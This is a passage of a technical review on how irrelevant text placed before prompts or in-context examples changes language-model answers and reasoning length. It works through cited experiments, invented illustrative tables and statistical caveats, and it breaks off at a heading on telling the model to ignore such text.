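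Even 10 tokens of filler had a measurable effect, so no tested length was clearly safe. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect. Moving gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort on MMLU-Pro sharply reduced both measures and raised clean accuracy from 81.2% to 87.9%, but worst-case losses were no smaller at high effort than at medium. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step lowered its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 points to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. One possible reason is that working through a problem can expose a calculation error more easily than a misremembered fact.

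Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tracked the sensitivity through training by testing successive versions of Olmo-3-7B on the original MMLU. It emerged during the first stage of training, as accuracy improved. In the next stage it rose sharply and then settled at a lower level, and it increased again when the developers trained the model to follow instructions and prefer better answers. Other model families showed a similar pattern. Worst-tail degradation was 24.5 points in the base version of gemma-4-12B and 40.7 in the instruction-tuned version, while accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%. Higher accuracy may explain part of the increase, since a model has to assign high probabilities to correct answers before those probabilities can fall far. But that can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3.5-9B, whose worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points with only a 1.3-point gain in accuracy.

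### Outcomes other than correctness

In the film-review prompt, every change of label changes whether the answer is correct. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without affecting any of the measures above, so recording the answer as well as its score is useful. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) also reports that irrelevant padding made some models refuse harmful agent tasks more often and others less often, although in its main results the padding came after the task.

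The length of a model's reasoning is a particularly sensitive outcome. In April 2026, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt marked the plays as old data, which should have made them easy to ignore, and contained no in-context examples. All five models reasoned for less time and scored lower:

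| Model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, with plays | Change in tokens | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% | 80.3% |

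The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy, though five models are too few to establish a rule. By Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models, the standard error of a difference in accuracy here is about two points. The losses of the first three models are therefore hard to attribute to chance, while those of Kimi and Gemini are less certain. Every model clearly reasoned less, with p-values below one in ten billion. The paper's headline figure of up to 74% less reasoning comes from tests in which the problem followed an earlier exchange in a chat. When the problem followed the Shakespeare text instead, the largest reduction was 66%, for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

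The models mostly shortened the checking that follows a first answer. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after an average of 797 tokens with the clean prompt and 698 with the plays. The reasoning after that point shrank much more, from 2,624 tokens to 1,677.

Shorter reasoning might mean that the model had written a more convincing solution. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took existing reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B generate 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare's plays in front. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no plays, 26% with 128 tokens of them, and 46% with 16,000. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, the leading text must have caused the difference. The plays also raised the model's confidence in the same unfinished solutions from clean prompts. It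 gave the highest confidence rating to 62% of them without the plays and to 90% with 16,000 tokens of the plays in front.

The content of the filler seems to matter little. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b used 11,055 reasoning tokens and scored 63.5%, almost the same as with the plays.

The effect depends on the model and the task. In the MMLU-Pro experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words reduced gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at high effort by 20%, from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. At the same setting, gpt-5.4's reasoning grew from 486 tokens to 536.

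## When noise comes before the examples

The only direct evidence about irrelevant text placed before in-context examples appears to come from one condition in a 2024 paper. Xu and colleagues put essays before the examples, and accuracy fell in both models they tested, each of which had only 7 billion parameters. Later experiments put irrelevant text before a question with no examples or inside the question, or moved the examples without adding noise. Their results help predict what current models would do, but none of these experiments repeats the 2024 test.

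### The Task Haystack benchmark

The essay condition was a side experiment in a benchmark called Task Haystack. The main test combines many tasks in one prompt, each in its own block with a written instruction and solved examples. The prompt ends by repeating the instruction for one of the tasks and giving a new input to label. The model has to use the matching block, wherever it appears, and ignore the rest.

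Xu and colleagues mostly used 16 English classification tasks, including spotting clickbait, puns and fake news about COVID-19, with 100 test questions each. They gave one to eight examples of each label, which made the prompts about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens long. They took the label with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, so the scores contain no sampling noise.

For each task, they compared the model's accuracy on the long prompt with its accuracy on a clean prompt containing only that task's block. They drew five sets of examples per task and five random orders of the tasks. For each task and order, the five sets give five pairs of accuracies, which they compared with a paired t-test. The model passes unless its accuracy is significantly lower with the long prompt at the 5% level. The pass rate is the percentage of the 80 tests (16 tasks in five orders) that the model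 passes.

With eight examples per label, GPT-4o passed 88.8% of the tests, Llama-3.1-70B 80.0%, Mistral-7B 47.5% and Yi-6B 38.8%. Mistral-7B had passed 91.2% with one example per label. It failed more tests with eight because the extra examples raised its accuracy on the clean prompt from 73.9% to 80.3% but hardly changed its accuracy on the long prompt (74.6% and 74.2%).

### Why a pass does not prove equal performance

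A test on five pairs of accuracies can miss a large loss. The statistic is

t = average loss / (s / √5)

where s is the standard deviation of the five losses. With five pairs, t has to exceed about 2.78 to be significant, so the result depends on how consistent the losses are as well as how large. Two invented tasks show the problem:

| | Points lost with each set of examples | Average loss | t | p | Result |
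|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 9, 1, 6, 0, 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.07 | Pass |
| Task B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.004 | Fail |

Task A passes even though it loses more than three times as much as Task B. The 95% confidence interval for Task A's average loss runs from a 0.6-point gain to an 8.6-point loss, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a serious one. To show that performance is practically equal, an experimenter would have to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and check that the whole interval lies within it.

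A model that the extra text did not affect would still fail about 2.5% of the tests by chance, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that running many tests at once raises the risk of false alarms. A model can also fail on some tasks without its average falling. With eight examples per label, GPT-4o failed 11% of the tests, but it averaged 89.1% on the long prompts and 87.5% on the clean ones because gains on some tasks outweighed losses on others.

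### Essays before the examples

A long Task Haystack prompt could lower accuracy because the needed examples are far from the question, because the other blocks distract the model, or because long prompts cause errors whatever they contain. To separate these causes, Xu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and FILM-7B under several conditions, with four examples per label.

In the condition they call Random, essays by Paul Graham came first, followed by the task's block and the test question. The essays made the prompt about as long as the one with 16 tasks, or roughly 16,000 tokens. The examples stayed next to the question, so distance between them cannot explain the fall in accuracy. Xu and colleagues plot the size of the fall but give only its direction in their discussion. Their other conditions give an idea of the scale:

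| Condition | Text before the test question | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Instruction only | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| Baseline | The task's block | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Random | Essays, then the task's block | below 78.6% | below 79.6% |
| Repeat | Many copies of the task's block | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Replay | Blocks for all 16 tasks, then the task's block again | 76.4% | 78.3% |
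| Recall | Blocks for all 16 tasks | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Remove | Blocks for the other 15 tasks | 71.5% | 71.3% |

The figures for Repeat, Replay and Remove are calculated from the changes Xu and colleagues report and their main accuracies. In Recall, the ordinary Task Haystack test, Mistral-7B scored 3.8 points below the baseline and FILM-7B scored 4.2 points below. Replay, which puts a second copy of the needed examples right before the question, recovered 1.6 and 2.9 of those points. The models still scored 2.2 and 1.3 points below the baseline, even though the examples were next to the question, as they are in the clean prompt.

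Xu and colleagues say that replaying the examples closes about half the gap. The share is 42% for Mistral-7B and 69% for FILM-7B. The remaining loss is the best available estimate of how much leading text lowers performance when examples follow it. This estimate is rough because the leading text in Replay consists of examples for other tasks plus an earlier copy of the right ones. The paper has no error bars, and differences of one or two points could partly be due to the choice of questions.

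Repeat contains no irrelevant text, but accuracy still fell by 1.3 points for Mistral-7B and 3.1 for FILM-7B. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that long inputs may cause errors even when everything in them is relevant. Excessive repetition is another possible cause. When they varied the number of copies, accuracy rose at first but declined beyond eight copies, and matching the length of the 16-task prompt takes about 16 copies of an average block. Shuffling the examples in each copy generally gave better results than repeating them in the same order, which also suggests that repetition caused some of the loss.

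More recent work has found losses from long relevant text without this repetition. When Rodionov and colleagues put mathematical proofs before bare mathematics questions, Qwen3.5-27B lost about as much accuracy as it did after Shakespeare's plays. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that, in settings where examples were already unhelpful, replacing random examples with longer ones from harder problems lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The paper attributes the fall partly to length and partly to the examples distracting the model from the problem it had to solve.

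The conditions in Task Haystack also allow a rough calculation of the interaction between leading text and examples. Replay can stand in for the prompt with both, and Remove for the prompt with leading text and a bare question:

Mistral-7B: (76.4 − 78.6) − (71.5 − 68.1) = −2.2 − 3.4 = −5.6

FILM-7B: (78.3 − 79.6) − (71.3 − 71.1) = −1.3 − 0.2 = −1.5

Both results are negative, so the leading text had a worse effect when the task's own examples followed it. This does not necessarily mean that the examples made the models more fragile. Blocks for other classification tasks, unlike essays, show a model that it should answer with a label, which helps most when it has no examples for the task at hand. A fair comparison would need a prompt with essays before a question without examples, but no condition included this.

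Two other features of the experiment limit how well it predicts results for the film-review prompt. Its prompts repeated the task's instruction after the essays, just before the test question, while the film-review prompt has no instruction and conveys the task only through its examples. Xu and colleagues also report averages rather than changes on individual questions, and averages can hide most of the effect. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put pseudo-words before bare questions, 88.3% of the total change came from the tenth of questions that gained most and the tenth that lost most, and these gains and losses largely cancelled out.

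### Tasks that a model learns from the examples

A model may have already learned a task, such as sorting news articles by topic, during training. Its accuracy then depends little on the examples, so a prompt that interferes with them does little harm. Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern by separating out the tasks on which a model did significantly better with four examples per label than with one.

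The tasks that benefited from examples had lower pass rates than the others in 10 of 12 models. Mistral-7B had five such tasks and passed 36% of the tests on them, compared with 82% on the other 11. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 40% and 90%. The exceptions were Yi-6B, where the difference was small, and GPT-4o, which passed 97% on the tasks that benefited and 76% on the rest.

The pass rate on the other tasks may also be high partly because some tasks are too hard for the model to learn from a few examples. Its accuracy on those tasks is low on both prompts, so it can't fall much further. Xu and colleagues therefore think the overall pass rate may overstate the model's performance.

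Part of the difference could also come from how they chose the tasks. A task counts as benefiting from examples if its clean accuracy with four examples per label is high compared with its accuracy with one. If the four-example accuracy is also the baseline, as the description suggests, tasks with a lucky set of examples are more likely both to enter the group and to show a loss afterwards. A split-sample check would remove this bias.

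These results come from the ordinary test, where the needed examples are buried among other blocks rather than placed after essays. They still suggest that a test of leading text may find no effect if it uses only familiar tasks, such as judging sentiment in film reviews, because the model hardly needs the examples for those.

### Moving the examples past the instructions

The 2025 experiment by Cobbina and Zhou comes close to this arrangement, because it puts other text before the examples without changing the examples themselves. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, using five examples and four placements:

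| Placement | Order of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | Examples, instructions, question |
| End of the system prompt | Instructions, examples, question |
| Start of the user message (the usual place) | Instructions, message boundary, examples, question |
| End of the user message | Instructions, message boundary, question, examples |

Averaged over all models, placing the examples at the very start gave the largest improvement over no examples on four classification and multiple-choice datasets. The abstract reports gains of up to 6 points for this placement but does not specify what they are measured against. The results section also reports a gain of 18% over no examples on MMLU. Moving the examples from their usual place to the end of the user message changed over 30% of predictions on question-answering tasks without improving correctness.

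The best placement varied by model. On news classification, Llama-3 3B did best with the examples at the start of the system prompt, while the 70B version did best with them at the end of that prompt. On school mathematics, the 70B model improved on 88% of questions with the examples at the end of the user message and on 21.5% with them at the start of the system prompt. On a sentence-inference task, moving the examples from the usual place to the start of the system prompt changed under 10% of the 70B model's predictions and over 20% of the 3B model's.

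The 30% figure has little to do with leading text, because it comes from placing the examples after the question. With a causal mask, the model processes the whole question before it reaches the examples.

The more relevant comparison is between placing the examples at the start and at the end of the system prompt. Accuracy was usually lower when they came at the end, after the instructions. One interpretation is that examples benefit from coming first, an advantage they would lose if any text preceded them. But the instructions are short and relevant, and moving the examples after them also brings the examples closer to the question. Because the experiment never placed noise before the examples, it provides only indirect evidence about the effect of noise there.

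The preference for the start may not contradict Task Haystack, where a second copy of the examples near the question raised accuracy, because the distances were very different. In Task Haystack the examples could be thousands of tokens from the question, while Cobbina and Zhou only moved them past instructions or the question itself.

### Recency and majority-label bias

The order of the examples and their balance of labels can also favour one answer. Recency bias here means a tendency to choose the label of the last examples before the question. Majority-label bias is a tendency to choose the most common label across all the examples. The film-review prompt has two positive and two negative examples, so majority-label bias should favour neither answer. Its last example is positive, so recency bias would make "positive" more likely for the fifth review.

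In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (2025), Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tested how the order of examples affects performance on four classification datasets, using the same balanced examples in every order. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 ranged from 0.714 to 0.741 across the orders, while the averages for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.3-70B varied by 0.015 or less. The largest difference on a single dataset was in sarcasm detection, where Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.706 and 0.778.

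The biases are easier to see on a rare label. In a set of tweets sorted by emotion, only 9% expressed optimism, and the F1 score for that label was:

| Model | Examples drawn at random | Balanced, random order | Balanced, optimism first | Balanced, optimism last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.637 |

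All three models scored 0.009 to 0.036 higher with the optimistic tweets last than with them first, which is consistent with recency bias. Balancing the examples helped the first two models more than changing the order did. Reducing majority-label bias may account for some of that gain, but balancing also ensures that rare labels are included, while a random draw can leave them out.

Order can matter much more in models that process images as well as text. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, used 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the test question. Accuracy was up to 47 points lower when that example came first than when it came later. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few problems.

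Leading text does not change the order or balance of the examples, or their distance from the question, so both biases are also present in the clean prompt and a paired comparison largely cancels them. The noise could still interact with them. If leading text weakened the earlier examples more than the later ones, for instance because the first example no longer opened the prompt, the last label would gain influence, and flips in the film-review prompt would tend towards "positive". An experimenter can check this by rerunning each prompt with the examples in reverse order and seeing whether the flips change direction.

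### Do examples shield the answer or give noise more to disturb?

Examples might weaken or strengthen the effect of irrelevant text placed before them. They might weaken it by establishing the task and answer format just before the question. But if a model relies on the examples, the noise might do more harm, because it can interfere with how the model processes the examples as well as the question.

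A small invented calculation shows that both can be right. Suppose that without examples the correct label's logit is 1.0 higher than the other label's, and that clean examples add 2.0 to this lead. Leading text reduces the lead by 0.5 through its effect on the question. It may also make the examples less useful:

| | Clean lead | Chance of a correct answer | Lead with leading text | Chance of a correct answer |
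|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1.0 | 73% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Examples, fully effective after the noise | 3.0 | 95% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Examples, half as effective after the noise | 3.0 | 95% | 1.5 | 82% |

If the examples keep their full effect, the noise lowers accuracy by 3 points, compared with 11 without examples, because the correct label has a larger lead. If the noise halves the examples' contribution, accuracy falls by 13 points. Noise that removes more than about 40% of that contribution lowers accuracy more with examples than without them.

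The clearest evidence that examples shield a model from noise comes from tests with noise inside the question. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual test of mathematical reasoning, added irrelevant context to the problems. Giving GPT-OSS 20B eight solved examples improved its accuracy by 0.8 points on the original problems and by more than 5 points on those with irrelevant context. Examples that contained irrelevant context themselves worked about as well as clean ones, so the benefit does not seem to depend on showing the model how to ignore it. The examples recovered only part of the accuracy lost to irrelevant context, and the noisy problems also left more room for improvement. The result covers just one model, because the others often did worse with examples than without. Sinha and colleagues, who shifted token positions without adding text, also found smaller losses when the prompt had five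 examples.

Other evidence suggests that examples do not fully protect against irrelevant text. Accuracy fell in the Random condition even though the task's examples came right after the essays. Scores also fell in the four-example test by *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, although the irrelevant documents there were placed with the test question. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* shows that changing the examples' inputs substantially lowered accuracy on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems, even though every label stayed correct. Text placed before the examples does not change their wording, but it can change the vectors that the model computes for them.

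Measurements inside open models suggest how this might happen. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put short texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of "Berlin". The sentence "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris", which works as a single in-context example, raised it by 1.8. If these effects added up, the example would outweigh the shorter sentence but not the longer one. Kukreja and colleagues measured each text separately, so the combined effect is unknown.

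They also identified attention heads that supported the right answer less when irrelevant text was present. These heads gave more weight to the irrelevant text and wrote more of its content into the final token's vector. Most of the lost support came from a weaker contribution by the question, which was the only other text in these prompts. The irrelevant text did not directly push "Berlin" down. A few-shot prompt also includes examples, and if the same heads draw on them, leading text could weaken the examples' contribution too, as the disturbance view predicts.

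A theoretical result gives a condition under which the noise should be harmless. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) analyses in-context learning with padding in the prompt and limits the resulting change in attention to the order of

m × exp(−Δ)

where m is the number of padding tokens and Δ is the gap in attention score between a useful token and the highest-scoring padding token. With 300 tokens of padding and a gap of 8, this is about 0.1. With 10,000 tokens it is 3.4, which is too large to guarantee anything, but a gap of 12 brings it back down to 0.06. Examples would act as a shield if they widened the gap, perhaps because their repeated format helps the model find the labels. The formula is an upper limit, so a large value does not mean that the answer will change.

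*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested filler in prompts with ten examples, but the filler came after each question, just before its answer, so the results do not settle how irrelevant text placed before the examples affects a model.

Changing the labels in the film-review prompt would distinguish between the two predictions better than adding more examples. A model can recognise a positive review without examples, so the existing prompt is a weak test of whether it still reads them properly after the pseudo-words. If the experimenter replaced "negative" and "positive" with "K" and "M" throughout, only the examples would show which letter goes with which kind of review. If leading text disturbs the reading of the examples, the log-odds of a correct answer should fall further with the letters than with the ordinary words. Otherwise,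 the fall should be about the same with both.

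## When the leading text is examples of another task

Leading text can also consist of solved examples of a different task, such as sorting headlines by topic:

```
Headline: Striker signs two-year deal with Leeds
Topic: sport

Headline: Central bank holds interest rates
Topic: business

Review: The plot drags and nobody on screen seems awake.
Sentiment: negative

(the other reviews follow, as before)
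```

The headlines are as irrelevant to the fifth review as the pseudo-words were, but unlike the pseudo-words, they have labels and the same format as the real examples. A model that infers its task from pairs of inputs and labels may treat them all as one set. It could then write "sport" after the last "Sentiment:", or classify the review by topic. The headlines could also help by showing that the answer should be a single word from a small set.

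### Changing task in mid-conversation

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four chat models a conversation history of six correctly answered questions from one task, then asked a question from another task. The new question had its own instruction but no examples of its task.

The following table gives the results for 99 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. The figures are percentage changes relative to each model's accuracy without a history:

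| Task in the history | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Answering questions about tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |
| More algebra (no change of task) | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |

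These percentages represent very few questions. Without a history, Mistral-7B answered 21 of the 99 correctly, fewer than expected from guessing, so its gain of 12.2% is between two and three questions and its loss of 22.6% is about five. The results are also unstable. After the questions about tweets, the main table gives GPT-3.5 a loss of 14.1%, but another table in the paper gives it a gain of 6.5% for the same six turns.

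In the test on film reviews, which had more than 1,000 questions, a change of task usually had little effect. Accuracy changed by less than 3% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and history. The exception was Llama-2-7B, which lost 5.3% after algebra examples.

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a sensitivity score that does not require the correct answers:

τ = average of log [ P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | h, u) ]

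Here u is the question, h is the history, and r\* is the model's most likely reply to the question alone. The score is positive if the history makes that reply less probable. For Llama-2-7B on film reviews after algebra examples, τ was 3.37. With natural logarithms, this means the history typically divides the reply's probability by e^3.37, or about 29, so a reply that had a 90% chance without the history would have about a 3% chance with it.

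The accuracy loss was far smaller than this ratio might suggest, probably because r\* is the whole reply. If the history makes the model write "positive" without an introductory sentence, the original reply becomes unlikely even though the label is the same. The highest score in the two main tables, 31.51, came from Llama-2-7B answering algebra questions after more algebra, with no change of task. A high score therefore means that the reply changed, not necessarily for the worse.

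To test whether any unrelated history would have the same effect, Gupta and colleagues had the two smaller models generate random conversations and put these before the questions. Accuracy on film reviews did not change, so the accuracy Llama-2-7B lost on them after algebra examples probably was due to the change of task. But accuracy on algebra changed with the random conversations too, especially in Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the change of task causes most of the damage. The film review results support this conclusion better than the algebra results do.

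More recent models also do worse after a change of task, but how much worse depends on the baseline. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) tested four models that process both text and images. After five examples of another task, GPT-4.1-mini scored 18.5% lower on average when the two tasks had different answer formats and 11.9% lower when they had the same format. The difference was not significant for the other three models with five examples. GPT-4.1-mini scored 35.5% lower when the task switched from text to images, and 4.5% lower when it switched from images to text.

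However, Kawarada and colleagues measured these losses against a history of examples from the right task, not against the question alone. This controls for the presence of a history, but it also counts the missing benefit of good examples as interference. If a model scored 70% on the question alone, 80% after examples of the right task and 70% after examples of another task, the measured loss would be 12.5%, even though the unrelated examples had not lowered its score.

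### A prefix that improves results

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that examples of other tasks can help. They put the same eight examples before every question, regardless of its task. Each example came from a different classification task and included an instruction that listed the possible answers, such as "agent" or "customer". No two examples shared an answer option.

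Across 119 tasks, the prefix raised scores by an average of 34.6% in models without instruction training and 12.3% in models with it. Ye and colleagues then examined the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 12 tasks:

| Text before the test question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.7 |
| Eight examples of other tasks | 44.2 |
| The same, with random inputs | 44.3 |
| The same, with random answers | 38.3 |
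| The same, with random instructions | 31.2 |
| Four examples of the target task | 56.7 |
| Four examples of other tasks, then four of the target task | 60.2 |
| Eight examples of the target task | 61.7 |

In the second-to-last row, the leading text comes before in-context examples of the target task. Leading examples of other tasks raised the score by 3.6 points in this arrangement, compared with 14.6 points when no target examples followed. Four more examples of the target task raised it by 5.1 points, only 1.5 points more than the examples of other tasks did.

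Ye and colleagues think the model learns from the prefix to match its answer to the options named in the instruction, and therefore focuses on the target task's instruction. The table supports this, since random instructions removed almost all the benefit while random inputs removed none. Adding one sentence with the answer options to the random instructions brought the score back to 38.9. In a smaller model, OPT-6.7B, the ratio of attention on the instruction to attention on the input rose from 0.62 to 0.68 with the prefix. But this rise doesn't prove that attention to the instruction caused the improvement, and Ye and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

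The prefix did not help every model. According to the appendix of the paper's 2023 version, it lowered the scores of OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, and FLAN-T5 copied labels from the prefix. Its developers had trained it to use in-context examples, so it may have treated the prefix as examples of the target task.

### When examples of another task help

Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, ran the closest comparison. They put one example of another task either before a bare question or before a solved example of the target task. Both versions included instructions. The following accuracies are for LLaMA-2 7B, averaged over five target tasks and then for one of them, judging the sentiment of financial news:

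| Example placed first | Average, bare question | Average, one target example | Financial news, bare question | Financial news, one target example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 45.2% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.4% | 34.5% |
| Film-review sentiment | 39.9% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 50.3% |
| Labelling names in text | 25.5% | 41.4% | 0.4% | 34.5% |

Chatterjee and colleagues found that examples from all ten source tasks they tried raised average accuracy when no target example was given, but examples from only four did so when a target example followed. The unrelated example probably helped mainly by showing the model how to answer. On three of the five target tasks, accuracy without any examples was 8% or less, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many replies were probably not recognisable answers. A target example also shows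 the format, so an unrelated one adds less and can still distract the model.

Placing the name-labelling example directly before a question about financial news reduced accuracy almost to zero. With a target example between them, accuracy was slightly higher than without the name-labelling example. This suggests that the target example kept the model from carrying over the wrong format. It does not show that the model judged sentiment well, because always choosing one of three equally common labels would also score about 33%.

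The subject of the unrelated example also mattered. The figures above come from examples chosen to resemble the test question in meaning. When Chatterjee and colleagues used a random example from a set of common-sense questions instead, accuracy on the bare question fell to zero on four of the five tasks. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025), which uses examples of one task to label data for another, still describes finding the best source task as an open question.

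Examples of other tasks therefore seem most likely to help when the model does not yet know how to answer and the examples follow a rule that also applies to the target, such as choosing an option named in the instruction. They seem most likely to harm when they repeat one set of labels or one format that the target does not use. Gupta and colleagues' histories repeated the same task six times in a row, while Ye and colleagues' prefix changed the task and labels with every example. No experiment has varied these features one at a time in current models, and the two studies also differ in their models and scoring.

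The film-review prompt has no instructions, so only the change from "Headline" and "Topic" to "Review" and "Sentiment" marks where one task ends and the other begins. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with no such marker. They trained small transformers to predict numbers from solved examples of linear and quadratic functions, then tested them on linear examples followed by quadratic ones and a final quadratic question. More linear examples increased the error on that question, and more quadratic examples reduced it, though each additional one helped less. The models were never trained on prompts that changed task and processed no language, so the result is only a rough guide to how a language model would respond.

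### Padding a good example

An unrelated example can also come from the same task as the question. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* describes an experiment with 318 competition mathematics problems, each paired with a solved paraphrase that used the same method. One such matching example gave higher accuracy than no examples or unrelated ones. The researchers then lengthened the prompt with copies of the matching example or with unrelated solved problems. With both kinds of padding, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below the accuracy with no examples.

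The paper plots these curves without listing their values. It does not say whether the unrelated problems came before or after the matching example, so those problems may have separated the example from the question. The paper concludes that length alone is enough to cause the loss, because the copies contained only good material. However, the researchers discarded pairs with the same final answer, so every copy also repeated an answer that was wrong for the test problem. Contextual entrainment could therefore explain part of the loss.

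The paper also reports how often Ministral-3-8B's replies matched the answer to an example instead of the test problem. The share was 15.1% with three examples in a prompt of about 3,900 tokens, and 64.3% with three longer examples in a prompt of about 11,100 tokens. In the longer prompt, these replies made up nearly nine in ten of the model's wrong answers. With a single long example in a prompt of about 3,800 tokens, accuracy was still 68.5%, so unsuitable examples alone do not explain the errors. As with rival codes in retrieval tests, the prompt contained several plausible answers, and the model often gave the wrong one.

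### Counting answers from the wrong task

To find out whether the form of unrelated examples matters, an experimenter can compare them with noise of the same length. For the film-review prompt, this takes four versions with the same reviews in the same order:

1. No leading text.
2. Pseudo-words, with as many tokens as the headline examples.
3. The headline examples with all their words shuffled, including the labels.
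4. The headline examples intact.

The shuffled version keeps the words "sport" and "business" but removes the pattern of inputs and labels. If the model writes "sport" equally often in versions 3 and 4, the presence of the word is enough to explain the output. If the model writes it much more often in version 4, it is probably carrying over the task or its format.

The model has to write its answer freely. If the experimenter compares only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", an answer of "sport" can never appear. The two tasks also need different labels, since a wrong "positive" could otherwise come from either one. Each answer then goes into one of four categories, as in these invented results for 200 reviews:

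| Leading text | Correct label | Wrong sentiment label | Topic label | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Pseudo-words | 178 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuffled headlines | 176 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Intact headlines | 160 | 22 | 14 | 4 |

The intact headlines produce 18 fewer correct answers than the pseudo-words. Topic labels account for 14 of those, and only two topic labels appear when the words are shuffled, so most of the extra loss comes from the model carrying over the headline task. Replies in the "anything else" category need to be read by hand, because they can include right answers in the wrong format, such as a full sentence or the correct label followed by a new headline. Gupta and colleagues found that some models produced more replies without a recognisable label after a change of task. An automatic scorer would count these as wrong even if the model had classified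 the review correctly.

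## Reducing the effect

The surest way to stop irrelevant text, such as headlines, pseudo-words or essays, from changing a model's answer is to delete it. The other remedies leave the text in the prompt and try to limit its influence. Researchers tested those remedies in related setups, such as with an irrelevant sentence inside the question, so the results indicate only roughly how well the remedies would work on text placed before in-context examples.

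### Deleting or shortening the text

If software builds the film-review prompt, it can delete everything before the first "Review:". This leaves the clean prompt, so the label probabilities return to their clean values on every question, including those where the leading text happened to correct a wrong answer. The shorter prompt also takes less compute to process.

Shortening the text is less reliable. Worst-tail degradation in gpt-5.5 levelled off after 100 tokens of pseudo-words, so cutting 10,000 tokens to a paragraph would have helped little. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also found a correlation of only 0.24 between that model's changes at 10 tokens and at 10,000, so a shorter text mostly affects different questions.

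Deletion becomes risky when nobody knows whether the text is relevant. A log or web page may contain the one fact that the answer depends on. For the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", Kukreja and colleagues found that a context stating the answer raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8, while the longer of two irrelevant sentences lowered it by 2.3. If r is the chance that a passage states the answer, keeping the passage changes the logit on average by

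4.8r − 2.3(1 − r)

This is positive when r is above about 32%. With the shorter irrelevant sentence, which lowered the logit by 1.1, the threshold is about 19%. On these figures, a passage with a 50% chance of being useful is worth keeping. But the figures come from a single easy question, and a logit gain matters little if the model would already answer correctly.

A practitioner who has to keep the irrelevant text can rearrange the prompt, for example by repeating the examples beside the question or moving them to the start. Neither change is certain to restore the score the model gets without that text.

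### Telling the model to ignore it

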